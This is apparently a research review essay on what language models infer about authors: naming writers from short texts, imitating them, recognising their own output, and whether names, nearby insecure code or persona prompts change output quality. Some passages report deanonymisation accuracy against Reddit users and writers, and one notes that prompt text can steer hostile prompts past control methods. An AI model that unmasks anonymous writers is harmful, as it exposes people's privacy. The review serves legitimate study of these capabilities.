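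The models' own explanations are weaker evidence of which cues they used. Piper found some of them absurd. Claude justified naming her by claiming that effective altruists (members of a movement she has long been associated with) famously love the film she had reviewed. The explanations in the larger study were more sensible. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of one review in an environmental science journal, citing the writer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view on income and happiness, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. Desai and colleagues also checked more than 5,000 outside facts that other models had cited to explain their answers about the conference reviews, and found that 96% were correct. But a correct fact may not be what led the model to the name, and nobody in either test removed the cited cue to see whether the answer changed.

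### Authors the model knows and authors it doesn't

A model can only name people it has learned about, and how much it has learned about them matters most. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 2% of Reddit comments when the user had no posts or comments in the same forum over an earlier twelve-month period, 13% when the user had 1 to 50, and 69% when the user had more than 500. For stories, it identified the writer every time when the writer's books had over 10,000 ratings on the website Goodreads, and 4% of the time when the writer had no profile there.

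Nobody outside the companies that train the models can look up how often a given writer appears in the training data. Desai and colleagues found that the model's own familiarity ratings are a good substitute. They gave it only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. Among 71 stories by writers it had rated 1.5 or higher on average, Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 40. Among the other 135 stories, it identified the writer of 1. On Reddit, a randomly chosen account that it could identify had an 89% chance of having a higher rating than a randomly chosen account that it could not. Ranking accounts by how much they had posted, instead of by familiarity, lowered this to 78%.

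This gives writers a quick way to estimate their own exposure, but it doesn't help someone unmask a stranger, because it requires knowing the name first. One model's ratings also predicted which authors a different company's model could name, which suggests that the ratings reflect how much of a person's writing is online more than quirks of the model that produced them.

More reasoning helps most with people who are only a little familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues sorted 216 Reddit accounts by how familiar Fable 5.2 rated them and varied how much it reasoned before answering. For the most familiar accounts, accuracy was 88% at the lowest reasoning setting and 89% at the highest. For accounts rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%, although there were only 19 of these. For unfamiliar accounts, it stayed at zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. The researchers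 compare this to recalling obscure facts, where reasoning can retrieve something the model has learned only weakly.

A model that doesn't know who wrote a text usually guesses anyway. Fable 5.2 gave no name for only 7% of the documents, though the prompt had asked for a best answer even when unsure. When the researchers asked about each Reddit comment five times, it gave the same username every time for only a third of the comments, and most of the changes were from one wrong name to another. Repeating the question is therefore an easy way to check an answer, though a model can also repeat the same mistake.

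When models name the wrong author, they tend to pick one they know well. This is clearest with text written by AI. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked which company's model had written each one. Fable 5.2 was right about 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It recognised nearly all of Anthropic's texts, but it also attributed so many of the other eight companies' texts to Anthropic that only 51% of its "Anthropic" answers were right. Some of these mistakes may reflect a real resemblance, because several of the smaller companies have reportedly trained models on Claude's output.

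A model that names the wrong person may still have inferred something true about the author. When Piper gave Claude passages by friends who publish little, it kept naming other members of the same circle, presumably because friends pick up each other's writing habits. Knowing the circle may help a model predict the next word almost as much as knowing the person. Desai and colleagues count a wrong name as an error however close it is, so their scores measure how often a model can identify the individual, not how often it correctly infers the type of writer.

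## Does the author a model can recognise also guide what it writes?

Claude Opus 4.7 could name Kelsey Piper from 125 words of her writing, so it presumably has some information about how she writes. But if someone pasted in half of an unsigned column by her and asked for the other half, it might still finish the column in its own ordinary prose. Attribution research measures whether a model can name an author when asked, not whether the same information shapes the model's writing when nobody has asked who the author is.

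Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, set the two tasks side by side. Attribution means finding the author with the highest P(author | text), and imitation means producing a text from P(text | author). Bayes's rule connects them. For two candidates, *a* and *b*:

P(*a* | text) / P(*b* | text) = [P(*a*) / P(*b*)] × [P(text | *a*) / P(text | *b*)]

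A model with accurate probabilities for how each person writes could therefore attribute texts accurately too. But accurate attribution doesn't require accurate probabilities for everything a writer does, because anything the two candidates do equally often cancels out of the ratio. Hamilton and Madison both averaged about 34.5 words a sentence, so sentence length doesn't help tell them apart, but an imitation of either man in twelve-word sentences would immediately look wrong. Counting "upon" separates the two very well, but knowing how often each man used it isn't enough to write a sentence like either of them. So we should expect models to recognise more writers than they can imitate.

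If a model uses the same knowledge to recognise authors and to write, it should be best at imitating the writers it recognises best. We should also be able to find a representation inside the model of who wrote the text so far, and changing that representation should change what the model writes. If recognition and writing use separate knowledge, a model might recognise people it can't imitate, or write in a distinctive style that it can't recognise.

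### Imitating Reddit users by name

Desai and colleagues tested whether a model is better at imitating authors it recognises. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and a forum for each, but no samples of the users' writing, and had it write two comments in each user's style. They then showed the comments to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written them. The table shows how often it named the user being imitated for at least one of the two comments. It splits the accounts by whether Opus 5.5 had rated the username as familiar and whether it had identified the account from real comments.

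| | Identified from real comments | Not identified from real comments |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar username | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Unfamiliar username | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 (0%) |

Among accounts whose usernames it knew, Opus 5.5 recognised its own imitations about eleven times as often when it could also recognise the real person, so knowing the username was clearly not enough. We would expect this if recognition and imitation draw on the same knowledge.

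The main weakness is that the same model wrote and judged the comments. If Opus 5.5 wrongly believed that a user always complains about compilers, it could put compilers into the imitation and then treat them as a sign of that user. This is less likely for the 166 accounts in the first cell, because Opus 5.5 had also recognised their real comments. But it may have recognised the real comments by topic, in which case an imitation on the right topic could pass without sounding like the person.

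Guessing could also produce some of this pattern. If Opus 5.5 tends to name a forum's best-known user whenever it is unsure, that user's real comments and the imitations would both count as recognised. Desai and colleagues report no control in which Opus 5.5 writes a comment for the same forum without a username. They note that they measured whether a model attributes the imitation to its target, and that a human reader might judge differently.

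Even if we take the test at face value, Opus 5.5 failed to recognise either of its two imitations for more than half of the familiar accounts it could identify.

### Imitating ordinary writers from samples

Models can't recognise most people by name, so other researchers have supplied samples of each person's writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) took texts by 400 people. They gave each model five samples by one person and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked it to write that text in the person's style. Classifiers trained on the people's real writing then guessed who had written each result. The table shows how often the imitated person was among the classifiers' top five guesses for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators in the study.

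| Kind of writing | Summary only | Summary and five samples | The person's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Reddit posts | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% |

The first two columns show that the samples added only four points to the news result. Without them, the model's articles were already attributed to the right journalist 88% of the time, because journalists tend to cover distinct topics and the summary reveals the topic. The samples helped much more with emails and blogs, so the models did pick up something from them, but on Reddit and blogs the imitations remained far less recognisable than the real texts. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference.

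These models date from 2024 and 2025. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. They measured style with LUAR, a network that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same author are close together. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. They counted an imitation as successful if it came within 0.26 of the reviewer's real text.

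Most of the models struggled to do this. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but Gupta and Ishihara found that it had reused whole phrases and sentences from the sample, far more than human authors repeat themselves. A model can score well by copying without learning how somebody writes. In most cases the models' texts also clustered away from the human ones, which suggests that each model kept its own tendencies in vocabulary and phrasing.

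Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, found an even larger gap. LUAR gave two texts by the same person an average similarity of 0.756 and two texts by different people 0.626. Imitations made with four prompting methods scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against the writing they imitated, so they resembled it less than a different person's writing did.

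The samples still had an effect. *PersonalBench* (2026), which has the same design of 50 authors and 1,000 generated texts and may describe the same experiment, also compared the imitations with one another. Two imitations of one author were more alike than imitations of two different authors 91.8% of the time. When the researchers compared imitations with real texts instead, the right author was closer only 63.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model evidently wrote in a consistently different way for each author, but the differences only weakly matched those between the real people.

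This may explain how Opus 5.5 could recognise its imitations when other tests find imitations so poor. A judge that shares the writer's idea of a person can detect a consistent imitation even if that idea is partly wrong. LUAR may score an imitation lower because it sounds like a machine, however well it captures the person's other habits. The two kinds of test also mostly cover different people. Wang, Tripto and colleagues chose everyday authors, while Opus 5.5 succeeded only with accounts that it knew by name or recognised. Running the Reddit imitations through an independent system like LUAR would help to establish how good they are.

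A model may also be able to do more than prompting shows. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), Zeng and Nini found that simple imitation prompts to GPT-4o failed to get past authorship checks. But Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time.

Post-training may be part of the problem, since it makes models worse at predicting arbitrary documents. The blogger dynomight showed an unpublished post to ten chat models and asked who wrote it. Eight were wrong, and five of them named Scott Alexander. A reader then pasted the post into a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, added the word "Author:" and let it continue. It wrote "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", the spelling used in an old subscription form on the blog, which suggests that the model was predicting the rest of a web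 page, as base models do. A friend of the blogger had also found that this base model mattered most for imitating the blog's style. This is an anecdote about one writer, but it suggests that researchers who test only chat models may miss some of what models learn about authors in pre-training.

### Reading and writing with the same numbers

Researchers have to look inside a network and change something there to find out whether it uses one representation of the author for both recognising the author and writing. Behaviour alone can't show this.

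The clearest case is still the chess network that Karvonen trained on game records. After each layer of processing, the network's state is a list of 512 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the total indicates whether the player is strong or weak. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible states. To intervene, Karvonen added a multiple of a direction to the state while the network was choosing its next move:

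new state = old state + α × direction

Here α sets the size of the change. If α is too large, the network produces illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen used only settings that kept more than 98% of moves legal.

The probe could tell weak players from strong ones, and moving the state along a skill direction changed how well the network played. For the main results, Karvonen computed this direction without the probe, by subtracting the average state in 2,000 weak games from the average in 2,000 strong ones. The probe's own direction worked almost as well. In games that began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 42.2%, compared with 43.2% for the difference between averages. So the direction that indicates how skilled the players have been so far also affects how good the network's next moves are.

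To check the explanation that random moves look like the work of poor players, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games containing random moves. The probe classed 99.4% of them as weak play. This fits the explanation, although the probe had only two possible answers and had not been trained on games like these.

The network estimates skill only roughly. When Karvonen trained a probe to predict exact ratings, it was off by 150 points on average, while a probe on an untrained network was off by 215. Most of the games fell between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor estimate is rarely far off. Skill was easiest to read from the network's last layer, and the position of the pieces from around layer 12 of 16. Karvonen suggests that the network first computes the board and several plausible moves, then uses the skill estimate to choose among them. This would fit the chess models that take a rating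 as input, which represent a threat and still play the novice's blunder.

An earlier case is the "sentiment neuron", found in a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). Karvonen notes that linear probes on this network beat the best existing sentiment classifiers. Much of the signal came from that single neuron, and fixing it at a positive or negative value made the network write positive or negative reviews. The network had learned to track the reviewer's opinion without sentiment labels, because the opinion helps predict the next character.

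Writing style is harder to isolate than skill or sentiment. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) built directions from a short sample of a person's writing. For each of several aspects of style, they had a model paraphrase the sample with that aspect reversed, for example by replacing figurative language with literal language. They then took the difference between the model's average internal states as it read the two versions. When they added a combination of these differences to the model's internal state as it rewrote another text, the rewrite's style moved towards the person's.

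With a version of the Qwen3 model, this method matched the target's style better than six alternatives, as measured by LUAR. Tran and colleagues excluded a seventh, plain imitation prompts, because it had scored well by copying the sample. The experiment shows that directions found when a model reads can affect what it writes. But the researchers chose the directions and added them by hand, so it remains unclear how much a model's writing depends on them when nobody intervenes.

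Wang, Lau and colleagues found another sign that attributing a text to its author and imitating an author's style overlap. They trained small add-ons to a language model while removing the internal directions most closely tied to a text's content, so that the add-ons had to rely more on style. This improved performance on both tasks. But they trained a separate add-on for each task, so the finding doesn't show that a model with one ability also has the other.

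### From someone's posts to their answers

In all of these interventions, the model continues writing the same kind of text. A harder test is whether information about a document's author carries over to a speaker answering questions. Cho and Cheong (2026) tested this in *Personality Latents*, using people's online posts and a small assistant model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

They represented each person by a vector of 128 numbers. A trained adapter turned the vector into 24 further vectors, which they placed before the prompt, where a written instruction would normally go. They adjusted each training person's vector so that the model gave that person's posts a high probability, with a penalty if another person's vector made the posts nearly as probable. The language model stayed fixed. For a new person, a second network estimated the vector from their posts, and they refined the estimate with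 60 more steps of adjustment. The training used no information about anyone's personality.

Cho and Cheong then gave the model the vectors of people it had not seen in training and asked it interview questions, such as what it would do in the first ten minutes at a party where it knew only one person. They scored the answers with classifiers trained on posts by people who had reported their Myers-Briggs type, a personality scheme with four two-way scales, such as introvert or extravert. The scores below are averages for 120 people. Each is the chance that the classifier ranks a random person from one side of a scale above a random person from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

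| What the model received | Everyday questions | Interview questions |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own vector | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| Five of the person's posts in the prompt | 0.592 | 0.656 |
| Another person's vector | 0.499 | 0.468 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.528 | 0.556 |

Something about the individual clearly carried over, since a stranger's vector brought the score down to chance. Cho and Cheong also connected the vectors to a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by training only a new adapter. The score was 0.592 with the right person's vector and 0.492 with a stranger's. The gap is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.198, but it suggests that the vectors can work with more than one model.

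The classifiers may be responding to favourite topics or vocabulary rather than personality, as Cho and Cheong acknowledge. When they replaced LUAR with a text representation not built to capture authorship, the interview score for the person's own vector fell to 0.686, only slightly above the 0.645 for five posts in the prompt. Every method gave weak results on two collections that use the Big Five traits, which have better scientific support than Myers-Briggs types. None of the ten directions along which the vectors varied most correlated significantly with any Myers-Briggs scale.

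The row for five posts is closest to ordinary use, because the model had to infer the person from text without a specially trained vector. The posts gave a modest advantage over no information, 0.06 on everyday questions and 0.10 on interview questions. A model can evidently express more about a person than it infers from a few of their posts.

### Recognising its own writing

A link between writing and recognition should be easiest to test on a model's own output. The model assigns a probability to every word it writes, and these probabilities would be excellent evidence of which texts are its own if it used them to judge authorship.

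In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) found some sign of this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then read the summaries, either as the ordinary Assistant or as one of the characters, and said whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it claimed 85–88% of the Assistant's own summaries at normal settings and almost none of those written by humans. It also claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries but only 5% of the pirate's.

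G. compared these answers with how uncertain the model was about each next word as it read. The more its uncertainty as the Assistant exceeded its uncertainty as the character who had written the summary, the less often the Assistant claimed to have written it (a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 characters). This links the judgement of authorship to the probabilities the model uses to write. But the Assistant could also deny writing a pirate's summary because it is full of pirate slang, which would raise the uncertainty too.

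When the model judged as a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of its answers was how much less uncertain it was in that character than as the Assistant on the same text. G. also tried 22 other characters as the point of comparison, but the Assistant ranked among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. G. interprets this as the model roughly comparing P(text | this character) with P(text | Assistant), the same kind of ratio that separated Hamilton from Madison. That would help explain why the model, judging as the pirate, claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, since a dragon's way of talking may be more likely from a pirate than from the Assistant. The evidence is correlational, and a rule based on it predicted the answers of new judges only moderately well (a correlation of 0.47).

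Results are much weaker for computer code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had five models solve programming problems, then asked each whether it had written a given solution. After correction for how readily each model says yes, accuracy was between 49% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. When a model saw its own solution beside another model's, it mostly chose the longer one as its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, which writes shorter code, and 32% of the time against GPT-5, which usually writes longer code. Across 14 such pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the judging model's own solution was longer.

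Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and type annotations from the code and standardised the formatting and local variable names. In ten of twelve repeated tests, the results fell to chance level, and in the other two they followed remaining differences in length. A simple classifier trained on examples could still tell most pairs of authors apart, so the models had written code in recognisable styles that they could not recognise when asked. Most of the five models were small or fast, and they had to answer in a single word, so stronger models that reason first may do better.

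Newer models recognise their own company's prose, as Claude Fable 5.2 did for nearly all of Anthropic's texts. But Desai and colleagues found that they rarely name the exact version. Opus 5.5 named the right version for about half of the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, and for none from the 24 models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. These results look more like ordinary attribution, in which a model recognises a style because it has read many examples of it, than like a model judging by its own word probabilities. If Opus 5.5 were using those probabilities, we would expect it to do best with its own generation of models.

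### What attribution leaves unexplained

An ideal predictor multiplies the probability of each author by the probability of what that author would write next. Attribution research informs the first probability by showing what kinds of evidence a text contains about its author, such as small words, favourite topics and self-citations. It also shows that models can combine this evidence well enough to pick out one person among thousands. It would therefore be surprising if models didn't also use it to predict the next word.

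But most of the authors that matter for prediction are unnamed, and naming tests are a poor measure of how well a model infers the type of writer. The chess network does not identify the players, but its rough estimate of their skill still changes its moves.

We can learn even less about the second factor from attribution. A model that recognises a writer might copy their vocabulary but not their opinions, or their opinions but not their mistakes. An assistant might copy none of these and reply in its usual voice. The imitation tests don't settle this either, because they ask the model to imitate someone. The test closest to ordinary continuation is a variation in which Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave the model the opening of the real text, up to 50 words, as well as the five samples. A classifier that judges whether two texts share an author then accepted more of the Reddit imitations (73%,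 up from 68%) but fewer of the blog imitations (15%, down from 19%).

A more direct test would give a model the unsigned opening of a new text by a writer it can name, and ask it only to continue the text. Researchers could then check whether the continuation contains things the writer is known for that aren't in the opening, such as a particular opinion or a recurring mistake. For comparison, they could use an opening in a similar style by someone absent from the model's training data.

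## Does a skilled author's name in a file improve what comes next?

If a model continues a text the way its inferred author would, then a skilled person's name at the top and good work in the text so far should each improve the continuation. Code is convenient for testing this because researchers can check a program for specific mistakes.

### One database task, seventeen versions

In the best-known test, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) studied GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. At the time, Copilot ran on a descendant of GPT-3 with further training on public code. It continued the file, so a name in the file was a cue about the document's author. By contrast, telling an assistant that it is an expert describes the speaker.

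In part of the study, Copilot's only task was to complete a Python function that removes an email address from every subscription list in a database. The completed function could contain a flaw called SQL injection. Programs send commands to a database in the language SQL, and if a program pastes a user's text straight into a command, a malicious user can type in a command of their own. The safe method passes the user's text to the database separately from the command.

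Pearce and colleagues made 16 versions of the file, each with one change, and requested 25 suggestions for every version. They used a code scanner to find the vulnerable suggestions. Some totals below are under 25 because not all suggestions were valid code.

| Change to the file | Vulnerable programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Names Andrey Petrov as author | 4 of 25 | 16% |
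| Names Hammond Pearce as author | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Misspells words in names and comments | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Asks for the function "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Keeps the database password out of the code | 8 of 25 | 32% |
| Adds a secure database function nearby | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Adds an insecure database function nearby | 17 of 18 | 94% |

Petrov is the lead author of urllib3, which the paper describes as Python's most popular third-party library. The researchers guessed that such widely used code had been through many security checks, and that his name would therefore be associated with good practice. Pearce is the paper's lead author. People often take the result to mean that a famous programmer's name makes the code safer.

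The results don't support this, because neither name's result differs reliably from the control. If Petrov's name had no effect and the suggestions were independent, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about a 73% chance of a gap at least as large as the one between 6 and 4. For Pearce's name, the chance is 14%.

The experiment was also far too small to detect a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 24% to 16% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent samples needed in each condition is roughly:

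n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.24 − 0.16)² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 25 suggestions per condition, even if the name had eliminated the flaw, the difference would have failed to reach significance about four times in ten.

Asking Copilot for 390 suggestions from one prompt would give a better estimate of how it responds to that file, but wouldn't show whether the author's name helps with other files, because every suggestion depends on the same wording and task. To find that out, researchers would need to add the name to many different tasks.

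Even trivial edits changed the count. Indenting with tabs instead of spaces gave 9 vulnerable programs, and rewording a comment without changing its meaning gave 10. Excluding the two versions with an added database function, the other 15 averaged 36%, so the control was on the low side. If those 15 had the same underlying rate, a spread at least this wide would occur about 18% of the time (chi-square test). So there is no good evidence that any of these edits mattered, including the misspellings. The misspelled file does differ from the control when only those two are compared (p = 0.04), but with 16 altered versions we should expect about one such result by chance.

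The evidence is stronger for the added functions. The insecure one raised the count to 17 of 18, which would happen about five times in a million if it had no effect, again treating the suggestions as independent. The evidence for the secure one is weaker when compared only with the control (p = 0.03), but the difference between 0 with the secure function and 17 with the insecure one is clear. These results come from one task, though, and Copilot has changed a great deal since. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the study after GitHub announced an upgrade to filter out common weaknesses, and still found vulnerable suggestions, for example for functions that should check who is calling them.

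### Copying a pattern or inferring a careless author

The model may have inferred from the insecure function that the programmer was careless, and then written as that programmer would. Or it may have copied the way the nearby function builds its database command. Either explanation fits the result, 17 vulnerable programs out of 18.

In the password row, keeping the password out of the code suggests a careful programmer but gives the model no secure database command to copy. It didn't lower the count. A comment stating that someone had fixed an SQL injection flaw didn't lower it either, giving 12 of 25. These results fit copying better than inference about an author, but the evidence is weak because samples this small could easily hide a real effect.

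A much larger study of newer models suggests the same thing. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 145 tasks built from real security flaws in 51 open-source projects. In each task, a model had to fill in a missing piece of code, given the rest of the file and sometimes other code from the project. The researchers tested whether the result worked, then attacked it to check for the flaw.

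In 74 of the tasks, the project contained another piece of code with the same weakness. Adding one such example to the prompt raised the share of programs that worked but were open to attack by 6.3 percentage points, even though the prompt also contained the code needed to do the task safely. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points, so the content of the nearby code matters, not just its length.

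Yu and colleagues also gave the models security-related code from a different project, and the share of secure programs went from 12.6% to 12.9%. The code should have helped more if careful code nearby makes a model write like a careful programmer in general. But a model may have recognised that the extra code came from another project, and so from other people, which would make it no evidence about the author of the current project.

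Copying can also make code safer, as one of their examples shows. An image library's GIF reader failed to check for images with zero width, although its readers for other formats did. When the prompt included one of those other readers, GPT-5.4 reproduced the check every time. When the extra code in the prompt had no such check, the model's code passed the ordinary tests but was vulnerable to the attack every time.

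Coding agents, which search a project themselves, face the same problem. On tasks where an insecure example existed, they came across it in 43–51% of runs, and those runs ended in exploitable code more often than the others (61.6% against 48.4%). This comparison is observational, since the agents chose what to read.

This study also shows how much data a reliable answer requires. Each main condition had 2,610 programs (145 tasks, six models, three runs), but programs for the same task or project tend to succeed or fail together, so the researchers estimated that they could reliably detect only differences of 5.6 points or more. They would probably have detected an eight-point effect, like the gap between the control and Petrov's name. But they didn't vary the author's name, so we still don't know whether a famous programmer's name improves the code that current models write.

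An experiment to separate copying from inference would vary two things. The first is the kind of flaw in the nearby code. For a database task, the nearby function could contain an insecure database command or an unrelated mistake, such as a weak method for storing passwords. If the model is copying, only the insecure command should make its new database command less secure. If it is inferring what the author is like, either flaw should, because a programmer who is careless about passwords is probably careless about databases too.

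Researchers could also vary who is credited with the nearby code, using a comment that attributes the insecure function to either the file's author or an outside supplier. If the model is inferring the author's skill, the supplier's mistake should matter less, but if it is copying, the credit should make little difference. The comparison also helps test whether the model has learned that bad code appears near other bad code, without representing an author at all. Researchers would need to run every version on many tasks and treat each task, not each suggestion, as an independent sample.

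There may be no clean split between copying earlier code and inferring its author. Programmers repeat themselves, so an ideal predictor of one programmer's next function would copy a good deal from the last one. The experiment could still show whether a model does more than copy.

Misspellings have a similar problem. The misspelled Copilot file could suggest a careless author, but some of the errors were in the names of functions and variables, which also indicate what the code is for. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and functions without changing what the programs did. The models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, generally did worse as the names became less informative, and when the names were misleading, the models often described what the names suggested instead of what the code did. Misspelled names can therefore make a model do worse even if it infers nothing about the author.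 A fairer test would misspell only words in a comment that is irrelevant to the task.

### Giving a label its meaning in training

A name can help only if the model has learned what kind of work goes with it. Petrov's name may well appear in training data next to good code, but his library, urllib3, sends web requests, so little of that code would show how to write a database command safely. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by adding their own labels to the training text.

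Gao and colleagues placed site names before web pages for most of training, and trained the network to predict only the page, given the name. The labels helped even when the researchers left them out at test time. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% over ten tests, against 55.7% for the same model trained without labels. The unlabelled model needed 50% more training text to match it.

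Surprisingly, replacing each site name with a random string worked just as well. The string doesn't describe the site, so the benefit in training must come from showing the model which pages belong together. The name's meaning does matter for telling the finished model what kind of text to write.

To test that, Gao and colleagues invented a web address to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com for science facts and socialskillsassessment.com for social situations. These sites don't exist, so the model could not have learned anything about them. Presumably it relied on words like "fact" and "quiz", which real quiz sites also use in their addresses. The average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, though the score on one of the easier science tests fell from 75.7% to 74.2%.

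The paper's introduction reports a six-point gain on a test of common sense from the invented label factquizmaster.com. The detailed results list that gain under factmonster.com, a real trivia site that may have been in the training data. The evidence for invented labels is therefore an average gain of half a point.

Later work found that such labels help only under some conditions. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained similar models on educational web pages. Full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, but only to 46.9% when it included none. They could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because their data, model and tests differed.

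Higuchi and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars suggest why the examples matter. Networks trained with three or all five of the labels did very badly after five-token prompts. But after 25 tokens, networks trained with one or three labels continued about 88% of strings grammatically, compared with 82% for networks trained without labels. Training with labels seems to help a network use the source once it has enough text to infer it.

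A quality score is the closest thing to a skilled author's label in these experiments. Fan and colleagues trained one model with a score for each page's educational value, then put "Quality Score: 5", the top of the scale, before the test questions. This raised the model's average from 46.6% to 47.0%, barely above the 46.7% of a model trained without scores. The training pages had only three different scores, which may be too few to be useful. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with scores ten times finer reached 47.3% with the label left blank at test time.

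In the same experiments, a model trained with web addresses learned to predict its training text faster than the others. The researchers attribute this to copying, because the end of an address often contains words from the page's title and the model can predict some of the text by repeating them. Across the different labels, better prediction in training did not clearly go with better test scores. But the labels seem to teach models something about writers. The researchers used a small classifier on the models' internal activity to distinguish the work of 13 Guardian journalists. Models trained with web addresses gave some of the best results, although no label had named a journalist.

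Developers have started to label the training text of large models. The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes starting each training text with a readable line that gives the text's type, language, subject area and source. A user of such a model could put a similar line in a prompt with some confidence that it will affect what the model writes.

Even a meaningful label can have less influence than the text below it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. If the prompt doesn't state the source, the model has to infer it, and a few Reddit-style sentences may be enough to make it continue in that style. Anyone who can add text to the prompt can therefore change what the model infers.

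To fix this, they supply the information through a separate input that the text cannot alter. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to receive descriptions of the coming text through such an input, and it followed them under hostile prompts that caused other control methods to fail on comparable models. The descriptions cover what the text will be like, not who wrote it. But an author's skill could in principle be supplied the same way, as one chess network already does with skill.

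### What a low rating hides

Every game used to train Maia-2, the chess network in *Playing Dumb*, was labeled with the players' ratings. Ratings are based on results against other players, so they indicate skill much more reliably than a name in a code file does.

Jiao and colleagues changed only the rating in positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move normally and after each of two interventions.

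| Rating given to the network | Unchanged | Relevant features amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The first column shows how strong the label's effect is. However, the researchers chose positions where the label makes a difference, so these figures don't describe Maia-2's play in general.

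The two interventions test whether the network still has the information it needs for the best move when the rating is low. In one, the researchers strengthened the internal activity associated with the relevant feature of the position, such as a threat to the queen. Strengthening random parts of the activity instead had little effect, with a result of only 16.3% in the lowest rating band. In the other, they retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of move.

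Two further results count against the possibility that retraining in the second test taught the network better chess. The researchers trained a separate final layer for each feature, and a layer trained on one feature generally did worse than the original on positions that depended on another, so it had not become better at chess in general. They also retrained the layer using only the network's internal states at the highest rating, then tested it at the lowest, where it still found the best move 80.0% of the time. The information must therefore be present in much the same form at both ratings.

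A test at the low rating would therefore badly underestimate what the network can do. The same results suggest that a high rating can bring out a good move only if the network can find one.

The features all describe the current position, so the experiment didn't test whether a low rating also leaves long-term planning intact. Jiao and colleagues also warn that language models may not work the same way. Maia-2 receives one of 11 rating bands through a dedicated input, whereas a language model has to learn from ordinary text what, if anything, a programmer's name implies about the next line of code.

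## Does telling an assistant it is an expert make it more accurate?

The instruction "You are a senior software engineer" is a cue about the speaker, unlike a programmer's name at the top of a file. People often add this kind of instruction, called a persona prompt, because they expect an expert character to get more answers right.

### Early gains, then large null results

An early experiment seemed to show that it does. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, gave Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT multiple-choice questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Each prompt included a question like "If you were a high school computer science expert, which answer would you choose?" The models did best when answering as experts in the question's own subject, less well as experts in related subjects,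 and worst as experts in unrelated fields. The paper shows the sizes of these gaps only in charts.

However, the experiment had no condition without a character. The closest substitute was the average score of four neutral characters: a student, an average student, a person and an average person. Telling a model to answer as an average student may well lower its score. With ChatGPT, the stronger of the two models, the neutral characters did about as well as the experts in related subjects. So the ordering may arise partly because telling a model it is an expert in the wrong subject lowers its accuracy.

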